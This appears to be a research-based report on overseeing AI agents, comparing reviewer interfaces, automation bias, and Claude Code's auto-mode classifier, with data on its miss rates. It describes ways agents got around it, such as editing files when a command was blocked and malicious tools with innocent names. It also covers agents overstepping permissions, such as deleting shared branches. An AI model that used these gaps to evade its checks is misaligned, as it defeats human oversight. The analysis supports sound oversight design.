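The *linked view* held the same facts as the log but organised them differently. It quoted the instructions at the top, highlighted the steps that led to the request, and joined them in one statement above the buttons. In the invoice case, people read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the accountant. The statement didn't call this a violation, so they still had to compare it with the instructions.

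| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Linked view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

Workload is a questionnaire score, where a higher score means more demanding work. Confidence error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right. Someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25.

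Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short prompt. Reorganising the same facts into the linked view lowered them by another 8.3 points, but this may be due to chance. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. There is slightly firmer evidence that the linked view saved time, about five seconds per decision compared with the log (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). People found the linked view and the log about equally demanding.

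The linked view did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the linked view. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than a company would expect. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people approved at the same rates as in the experiment, reviewers using the short prompt would let through five or six unsafe requests and refuse 82 good ones. With the linked view, they would let through two or three and refuse 140 good ones. If the median times are close to the averages, the reviews would take about 4.5 hours with the short prompt and 9.2 hours with the linked view. Stopping three more unsafe requests would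 therefore take nearly five more hours and lead to 58 more mistaken refusals. That's worthwhile if a leak would ruin the company, but not if the worst outcome is a misfiled receipt. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably also approve more requests, both safe and unsafe, than people did in the experiment.

The statements that volunteers read were also always correct. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce such statements flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as undetermined. It detected 69 of 80 violations that had built up over several steps when the records were complete, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. A reviewer who trusts an incomplete statement may approve something they would have caught in the log. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that a further study should show people deliberately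 wrong statements.

### Histories and summaries

Other tools help reviewers navigate the agent's record. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test in which eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They answered faster with a new viewer than with an existing one, and got 93% right instead of 80%. The questions asked for facts such as which files the agent had produced, so the test measured how well people find information more than how well they judge it.

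Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked people to judge an agent's work, and the results were less encouraging. In the second of their three studies, each with 12 people, participants had to decide whether an agent's answer to a question was correct. They noticed wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with citations, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People also took longest with the checklist. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

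For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full history. People who spotted a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but accuracy barely changed. Confidence among people who wrongly accepted an answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist's design may have contributed to this, because it relied on the agent's own reasoning and showed a green tick even where the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Hossain and colleagues' software avoids this error because it ignores the agent's description of its work.

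Many reviewers won't look beyond the summary of an agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, and a small study in which engineers paid less attention as a task went on. If the agent writes the summary, it decides what these reviewers will know about its work.

### Automation bias

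The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to delete the 412 customers. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. If the screen left out the mailing list, the reviewer might never ask what else uses the database.

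Researchers disagree about how strong the bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with little reason to be careful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, found the bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but seemed to make the errors it caused worse.

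The safety report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI only when checking its answer was easier than solving the problem alone. So an explanation is most likely to help if it points to something the reviewer can verify quickly, such as the 41 records that match on name only.

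### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, using measures that psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

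The best-known test with AI is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

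When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those with a forcing design and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing therefore prevented less than half of the harm from the wrong suggestions. The experiment did not show that answering first worked any better than waiting or clicking.

Across all the questions, people were right 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. A company whose agent is nearly always right might therefore see slightly worse decisions on average, and should use forcing only where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. Staff may also resist forcing. In the experiment, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse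 they did when the AI was wrong.

Later results are mixed. In a study cited by *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and wrote a reasoned decision. Some had an AI chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time and some not at all. People who began on their own wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes, but those who had the chatbot from the start did better when they had 10.

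Approving an agent's request is a smaller task than writing an essay, so the exact times don't apply here. But the experiment is a reason not to force people to judge first when they are short of time. That would limit the practice to the few requests in a busy queue that are serious and can wait.

### Explanations, critiques and counter-arguments

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an AI's advice help people and which mislead them. They asked ten groups of people to check whether AI-written sentences were true, and showed each group different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

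People judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% when they saw only search results and quotations. This evidence helped when the AI had reached the right verdict and did no harm when it had not. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose further, to 86%, if the AI was right, but was significantly lower than the unaided group's if it was wrong. People also relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict with a confidence score. This is a reason for the shop's screen to show which records are doubtful instead of a figure such as "87% confident".

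In a later round, with more practised people, the quoted evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were when working alone. A company therefore can't assume that a tool that helped its new reviewers will still help them a year later.

Jain and colleagues tested whether counter-arguments could remedy one-sided advice by showing one group two AI arguments, one that a sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This didn't help people when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and the researchers think people may have ignored both arguments. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a similar idea by showing people a model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not improve significantly on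 those it had got wrong.

Critiques can also make reviewers think alike. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 based on the same AI critique. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to prove much, but if a shared critique does make ratings more similar, a company that asks for two approvals may be getting something closer to one independent judgment.

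### Ranking requests

When reviewers can't read everything carefully, software can put the most important requests at the top. A sensible ranking combines the possible loss, the chance of an error and the time left to decide. A request that must be decided within five minutes may have to come before a riskier one that can wait until tomorrow.

Jain and colleagues' results offer some support for ranking by the machine's confidence. Their fact-checker alone was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When people took over the 280 with the lowest confidence, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they also had the search results and quotations.

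But the ranking missed more than half of the fact-checker's errors. Of about 236 errors, about 111 were in the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 or so were in sentences the fact-checker was confident about, so no one checked them. A company that ranks requests should also review a few chosen at random from the bottom of the list, especially if an attacker could make a dangerous request look routine.

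### Paying for the time saved

All these tools save time by choosing what the reviewer sees, and that choice affects the decision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes this effect in people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's actions and became more vulnerable to tricks elsewhere on the page.

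A company can reduce this risk by letting reviewers look at the material behind the tool's output, though this takes time. Suppose the shop's four reviewers together get 100 requests an hour, and a tool cuts the review time for each request from two minutes to one. That saves 100 minutes of work an hour. The times in the table are hypothetical.

| Remedy | Used on | Extra work per hour | What it still misses |
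|---|---|---|---|
| Open the raw record behind the main claim | All 100 requests, 15 seconds each | 25 minutes | Events that the software never recorded |
| Check an independent source, such as the database itself | The 10 riskiest, 3 minutes each | 30 minutes | Errors that both sources share |
| Judge before seeing the recommendation | The same 10, 1 minute each | 10 minutes | Facts that the screen leaves out |
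| Have a second person review the full record without the tool | 5 at random, 4 minutes each | 20 minutes | Most rare errors |

Together the remedies take 85 minutes, so the shop would keep only 15 of the 100 minutes it saved. It would probably do better to use only some of the remedies. Raw records are worth linking to every request, but making people open them every time may achieve little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people sometimes saw evidence of a hidden fault (a program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them) and still failed to deal with it. They did better in a second round because they aimed their checks better, not because they checked more often. Checking an independent source adds the most work in total and makes most sense for irreversible actions.

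The unaided reviews are the only item in the table that tests the tool on ordinary requests, and they also keep reviewers in practice. Five an hour comes to 40 in an eight-hour day. If the tool hides something important in 2% of requests, there is about a 55% chance that the day's sample includes at least one such request. The second person may be wrong, so each disagreement needs a closer look. If those checks keep finding the same missing fact, the shop should add it to the screen, and until then it should stop relying on the faster review times for that kind of request.

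## Automated checks that approve or block on a person's behalf

Even with the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, people took about 33 seconds per request. At that rate, a system taking 1,000 actions an hour would create more than nine hours of reading every hour. An automated approver is a program or model, separate from the acting system, that approves or blocks requests on a person's behalf.

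The simplest approvers apply fixed rules, such as the €2,000 limit on the purchasing agent's orders. Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they can't determine whether the user wanted a folder deleted. An approver built on a language model can compare the deletion with the user's request, though it may make mistakes. In Claude Code's auto mode, a well-documented example, a second AI model called the classifier reviews many of the agent's actions before they run.

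### How auto mode decides

Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). Each action the agent then proposes goes through checks in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation.

1. *The user's own rules* come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a question to the user.
2. *Routine actions* go ahead without review. These are mainly reading files and editing files in the project folder, except sensitive ones such as the agent's own settings.
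3. *The classifier* judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. *After a block*, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the task.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that responded to a vague request about branches by trying to delete some from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the deletion would be irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

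The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could influence its decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker may have planted instructions. Without this context, the classifier can't determine, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up.

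By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and destroying files that existed before the session. A user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action and its target, but no request from the user can lift a "hard deny" rule. The built-in hard deny rule blocks sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

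Some actions never reach the classifier because, by default, only a person can approve them. Examples are deleting the user's entire home folder and using a tool that requires the user's consent. If nobody responds to the home folder request within two minutes, the software refuses the deletion.

Auto mode pauses after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes once the user approves an action by hand. Users can't change either limit. In an unattended run, nobody can give that approval. The preview version ended the run at that point, but the software now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 30% in three attempts and 90% in 20. Real retries resemble each other, so these figures are probably too high, but an agent that can keep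 trying is clearly more dangerous than one that has to stop.

The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second stage reasons at length about the actions the first flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's sessions, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its permission, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

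| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the false blocks in 10,000 harmless actions from 850 to 40, but it also lets through more than twice as much real overstepping. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

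### From preview to default

Auto mode came out on 24 March 2026, according to The Prompt Shelf, a website about AI coding tools. It began as a research preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to a setting that skips permission checks, but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. On 22 October, it said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. In recent versions of Claude Code, auto mode is the usual starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

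At first, auto mode was mainly for people who would otherwise have had no checks at all. As the default, it also replaces human approval, which is harder to justify. Anthropic defended the new default by arguing that most human review isn't careful. But when it described the design, it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

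### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a study of coding. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

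The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the other figures in the table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
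| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Repeated prompts may have worn the testers down, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

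The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not carry over to ordinary work. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect.

The result also depends on the conditions under which people review. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who had only a few requests to judge and no other work, refused about three-quarters of the unsafe ones with the best screen. Anthropic's 13.6% comes from people who were interrupted in the middle of a task, so it is weak evidence of how well they could review under better conditions.

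The study also gives no false-block rate, and a program that refused every command would have scored 100% and been useless. The 0.4% rate from the earlier test can't be used instead, because it comes from an older version and different work. Even a low rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a classifier with an 89% block rate and a 0.4% false-block rate stops about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Those mistakes are tolerable when the agent can find another route, but less so when the harmless action is an urgent repair.

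Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted on his blog in August that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval. He also noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic commissioned adversarial tests from outside firms and used some of the results to strengthen the classifier.

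### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. For each session, an AI model rated the harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database.

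Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurred across all sessions.

For example, suppose the software flagged 1,000 of 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 3,000 of 100,000 sessions in auto mode. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions (2.4%). Auto mode would have done slightly more harm per session overall, despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions. The comparison reverses whenever the software flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, which could happen if auto mode sessions are longer or more ambitious.

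Auto mode was also still optional in those months, so more careful teams may have chosen it, or teams with riskier work may have kept manual approval. Anthropic could settle the question by assigning the mode at random and counting serious harm across all sessions, including those nobody flagged.

### Independent tests

Two university groups have tested auto mode on harder cases, but neither repeated the comparison with human testers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but not the exact target, scope or risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the ones it should have stopped.

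One reason was that 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. If the usual command for removing something was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous tasks on purpose and don't think their figures contradict Anthropic's. Their test also predates the changes Anthropic made before August.

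Other dangers can't be seen in the command itself. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests. The program that downloads them is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. The agent is following ordinary instructions, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar weakness with 102 tasks in which a tool with an innocent name secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe versions. The classifier was an OpenAI model and the agent was a model from another company, so these figures don't measure the product as Anthropic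 sells it.

An approver needs to be measured by both how much harm it lets through and how many safe commands it blocks. When Wu and colleagues' own approver read the full conversation but didn't see the command's effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe commands that looked the same as harmful ones. Making an approver stricter doesn't help it tell such commands apart. The approver did much better with a report of what the command had done in a sealed copy of the project, which let it check the effects before they became final.

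### When two checkers miss the same commands

A company could have a person review whatever the classifier allows, but how much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous commands. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those commands get past both. But suppose half the dangerous commands are easy and neither checker misses any of them, while each misses 20% of the hard half. Each still misses 10% overall, but even if their mistakes on the hard commands are independent, 4% of the hard commands get past both, which is 2% of all the dangerous commands.

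Ghanem measures this with the coincident-failure ratio. He defines it for a system that makes errors and a checker that looks for them, but the same comparison works for two checkers:

ratio = share that both miss ÷ (share the first misses × share the second misses).

If the checkers miss things independently, the expected ratio is 1. A higher ratio means they tend to miss the same things, and a lower ratio means each tends to catch what the other misses. In the example above, the ratio is 2.

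In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 commands (11.0%) and the testers missed 910 (86.4%). If their mistakes had been independent, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands (1,053 × 0.110 × 0.864). They missed 110 of the same commands, about 1.10 times the expected number.

The testers missed so many commands that this ratio could not have been higher than 1.16, so its closeness to 1 is weak evidence of independence. Even if they had missed every command the classifier missed, both would have missed 116 commands, compared with the 100 expected if their mistakes were independent. The number of commands the testers caught is more informative. With independent mistakes, they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses (13.6%), but they caught 6. The commands that fooled the classifier were probably harder for people too. Anthropic doesn't report how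 many different commands it used, and if many testers saw the same few, one or two unusual commands could also explain the difference.

Adding this human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous in ordinary work, people would have to read about 175,000 prompts to block one more dangerous command, which would take nearly 490 hours at ten seconds per prompt. A person who reviewed only a few serious actions a day, with better information, might add much more.

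The classifier may also miss the same risks as the agent, because both are normally Claude models. Ghanem argues that models with shared training data or a common origin tend to have the same blind spots. To test this, a company could compare how often the classifier misses dangerous actions that Claude proposed with how often it misses similar ones from other sources. Anthropic's early miss rates of 17% for real overstepping and 5.7% for artificial leaks come close to such a comparison, but the two sets contained different kinds of danger, which could explain the gap.

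Using another company's model as the classifier may help, though perhaps less than expected. Ghanem cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of AI-written programs, in which a majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. Even two very different checkers will fail together if both receive only the name of a malicious tool.

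### Who decides now

One view is that people keep control of auto mode because they set its rules and deal with the exceptions. Ghanem's account supports this, since it holds that people must decide what the system is for, answer for its results and be able to stop it, none of which requires approving single actions. The study with testers suggests that people who clicked through prompts had little effective control to lose. People may well influence the agent more by spending an hour on its rules, or on its plans (which users reject far more often than single commands), than by spending that hour approving prompts.

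The opposing view is that authority has in practice passed to the classifier and to Anthropic. Users still have the formal right to approve actions themselves, but a command that the classifier wrongly allows will run before anyone can object. Anthropic writes the built-in rules and the instructions for applying them, chooses the default classifier model, and sets how many actions must be blocked before a person takes over.

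Anthropic also changes the default rules. In the preview, they blocked agents from sending new code directly to a project's main branch, which skips the usual review by a colleague. The current rules allow it, although the classifier still checks the content for secrets and other dangers. This may be reasonable for someone who works alone, but if a company relied on the old rule and didn't notice the change, Anthropic in effect moved an action to a lower tier on the company's behalf.

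People also handle fewer exceptions than the first view suggests. When the classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification, but the agent usually finds another approach by itself. A person has to step in only after repeated blocks or when a rule requires it.

Both views can be right, depending on the user. A company that writes its own rules, studies the records and tests the classifier is making its decisions in advance, as it would with an envelope. Someone who accepts the default and never reads the rules is leaving those decisions to Anthropic.

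### What the owner must be able to inspect, change and switch off

The first view holds only if the accountable owner has real power over the approver. Anthropic's configuration guide and other documentation describe many of the necessary controls, but each control has limits.

| The owner must be able to | What auto mode offers | What the owner still has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | A command that prints the built-in rules and those in force | The rules are ordinary prose, so reading them doesn't show exactly how the classifier will apply them |
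| Inspect decisions | A list of blocked actions, usually with the rule that applied | Dangerous actions that the classifier allowed are not on this list, so someone must sample the session records |
| Require a person's approval | Rules that always ask before certain commands | These rules match the wording of a command, so the same command in another form can avoid them |
| Prevent others from loosening rules | Central settings that developers can't remove | A developer's exception can override a company's "soft" block, but not a hard one |
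| Switch it off | A central setting that disables auto mode, even in running sessions | The work then needs another form of approval |

An owner can also weaken the rules by accident. Custom rules replace the whole built-in list unless the owner includes a marker that keeps the defaults. An owner who adds one hard block but forgets the marker removes the built-in ban on leaking data.

Reading the rules doesn't show whether the classifier still works after an update. The classifier was Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's early account, while the current default is usually Sonnet 5, and recent versions let users choose the model. Ghanem recommends measuring the coincident-failure ratio again whenever a model changes. A company could also run the same set of seeded errors and harmless lookalikes through each new version in a test environment and record how often it blocks each. With 100 dangerous commands,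 the company would notice a drop in the block rate from 89% to 70%, but a drop to 85% could easily be chance.

The owner also needs a plan for when auto mode is off. If everyone goes back to approving each command, the company may get the kind of review that caught 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Claude Code has another mode that runs basic actions, such as reading project files, and commands from a pre-approved list, and refuses anything that would require asking a person for approval. With a well-chosen list, some agents could keep working while people review the few urgent actions that fall outside it.

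## Holding, slowing, stopping and undoing actions

An automated approver can judge an action in the few seconds before it runs. A person usually needs longer, so a company that wants people to judge some actions has to hold those actions back, slow the agent down, stop it midway or reverse what it has done.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Time needed | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The agent proposes an action of a listed kind | Waiting time plus review time, before the hold ends | The software refuses the action |
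| Veto window | The agent announces an action | The same, before the window closes | The action goes ahead |
| Limit on speed or intake | The agents reach a set rate, or the reviewers a set workload | None at that moment, because someone set the limit earlier | Further actions wait |
| Stop during execution | A person or a monitor notices a fault | Detection, decision and shutdown, before the harm | The action continues, unless the monitor can stop it alone |
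| Reversal | Someone discovers a bad result | Detection and repair, while repair is still possible | The harm becomes permanent |

### Silence as refusal or as consent

Suppose Ruiz's purchasing agent prepares an order above its limit. Under a hold, the software cancels the order unless she approves it within four hours. Under a veto window, it tells her that the order will go out in four hours unless she objects. She has the same authority and the same time in both cases, but if she is ill that day and doesn't respond, the order is cancelled under the hold and goes out under the veto window.

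A veto window saves her clicks but very little reading. If one order in 100 is wrong, she has to answer 100 requests under a hold and object to only one under a veto window, but either way she has to read all 100 orders to find the wrong one.

Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, argued in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that autonomous weapons should treat silence as refusal. American policy requires commanders to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Oktenli argues that if a weapon acts by default while a person watches, it acts without authority whenever it finishes before that person can step in. The system should therefore hold for a limited time before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive. He calls this failing "toward inaction". A mechanism outside the AI model should enforce the hold, because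 an enemy who can feed the model false information may be able to disable restraints built into the model.

Besanson also wants the software to treat silence as refusal, and more strictly than an explicit no. If a manager says no, the agent may look for another plan, but if nobody answers in time, the whole run ends. This wastes the agent's work, but it keeps the agent from trying one variation after another while nobody is there.

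The two defaults have different costs. Let p be the share of unanswered actions that are wrong, L the loss from a wrong one and B the cost of refusing a good one. Refusal is the cheaper default when

p × L > (1 − p) × B.

If 1% of Ruiz's unanswered orders are wrong and a wrong order costs €5,000, treating silence as consent costs an average of €50 per order. If refusing a good order costs €20 in delay, treating silence as refusal costs about €20 per order and is the better default. If a refusal would make the shop run out of boxes and lose €200, consent would be cheaper.

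This comparison assumes that p is fixed, which makes silent consent look safer than it is. An attacker who knows that silence means yes can submit a bad order at three in the morning or bury it among hundreds of others. A refused order can also go out the next day, but some actions can't be undone once they go ahead. A veto window therefore suits actions that people can undo, and only if the software confirms that somebody has seen the notice.

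Refusing requests that miss a time limit also blocks harmless ones. In the earlier example, with four reviewers and 100 requests an hour, about 29 requests an hour would miss a five-minute limit. The software would refuse all of them, and nearly all would be harmless.

### When inaction does the damage

Refusing to act keeps people safe only if nothing bad happens while the system waits. A robot that freezes while lowering a heavy load, for example, can still be dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design for supervising robots in which the robot stops everything if the supervising software crashes, but acknowledges that stopping may itself cause failures in time-critical work.

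Even a simple stop can hurt someone. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. Operators of a chemical plant have to shut down equipment in a particular order. The EU's AI Act calls for a stop that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, but Perez finds that laws rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

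For these cases the owner has to choose a fallback in advance. If a security agent detects an intruder and no analyst answers within a minute, the software could block the intruder's address for ten minutes and ask again. The attack can't continue from that address, and if the alarm was false, a customer loses access for ten minutes. The best fallback is the one that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong, which sometimes means acting rather than waiting.

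### The Patriot losses of 2003

Sometimes neither acting nor waiting is a safe default. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, risked killing people on their own side if they fired at a friendly aircraft, and being hit by an enemy missile if they waited too long.

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three airmen died. A Patriot system also wrongly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the incidents. Fox News reported that the board's summary still called the Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

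The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as a missile heading for the battery. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed. The Register (2004) reports that the British account also described the Patriot crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

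The crew had the authority to hold fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, they had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Holding fire slightly longer might have saved the aircraft, but it could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

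Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an American Army briefing from that year. The briefing recommended that crews operate the Patriot manually and that commanders avoid "autonomous fire units", meaning batteries that fight without a link to a higher command. It also called for better communications and for areas set aside in advance as safe for friendly aircraft. Earlier exercises had shown that the Patriot identified too few aircraft reliably.

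Manual operation leaves the decision to the crew but gives them no extra time to make it. Safe areas help more when time is short, because commanders draw them before the battle and the crew only has to check whether an aircraft is inside one. Better communications also help, because a crew that can see the wider air picture may recognise a friendly aircraft within the minute.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

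An automatic pause can help even when it is far too short for a person to decide anything. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered, in what is now known as the flash crash. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate the American futures and securities markets.

Much of the selling took place in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. One firm's program had begun to sell 75,000 contracts and by 2:45 p.m. had sold about 35,000, worth $1.9 billion. According to the report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), longer-term sellers sold a net 80,000 contracts over that period, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

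A fall in price can cause further falls because many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale lowers the price and may trigger the next. The Chicago exchange's software checked for this danger and, at 2:45:28, halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011).

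During those five seconds the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and then began to rise. Nobody had to notice the problem or approve the halt, since the exchange had chosen the trigger and the response beforehand. The halt also ended automatically, so a mistaken one would have interrupted trading for only five seconds.

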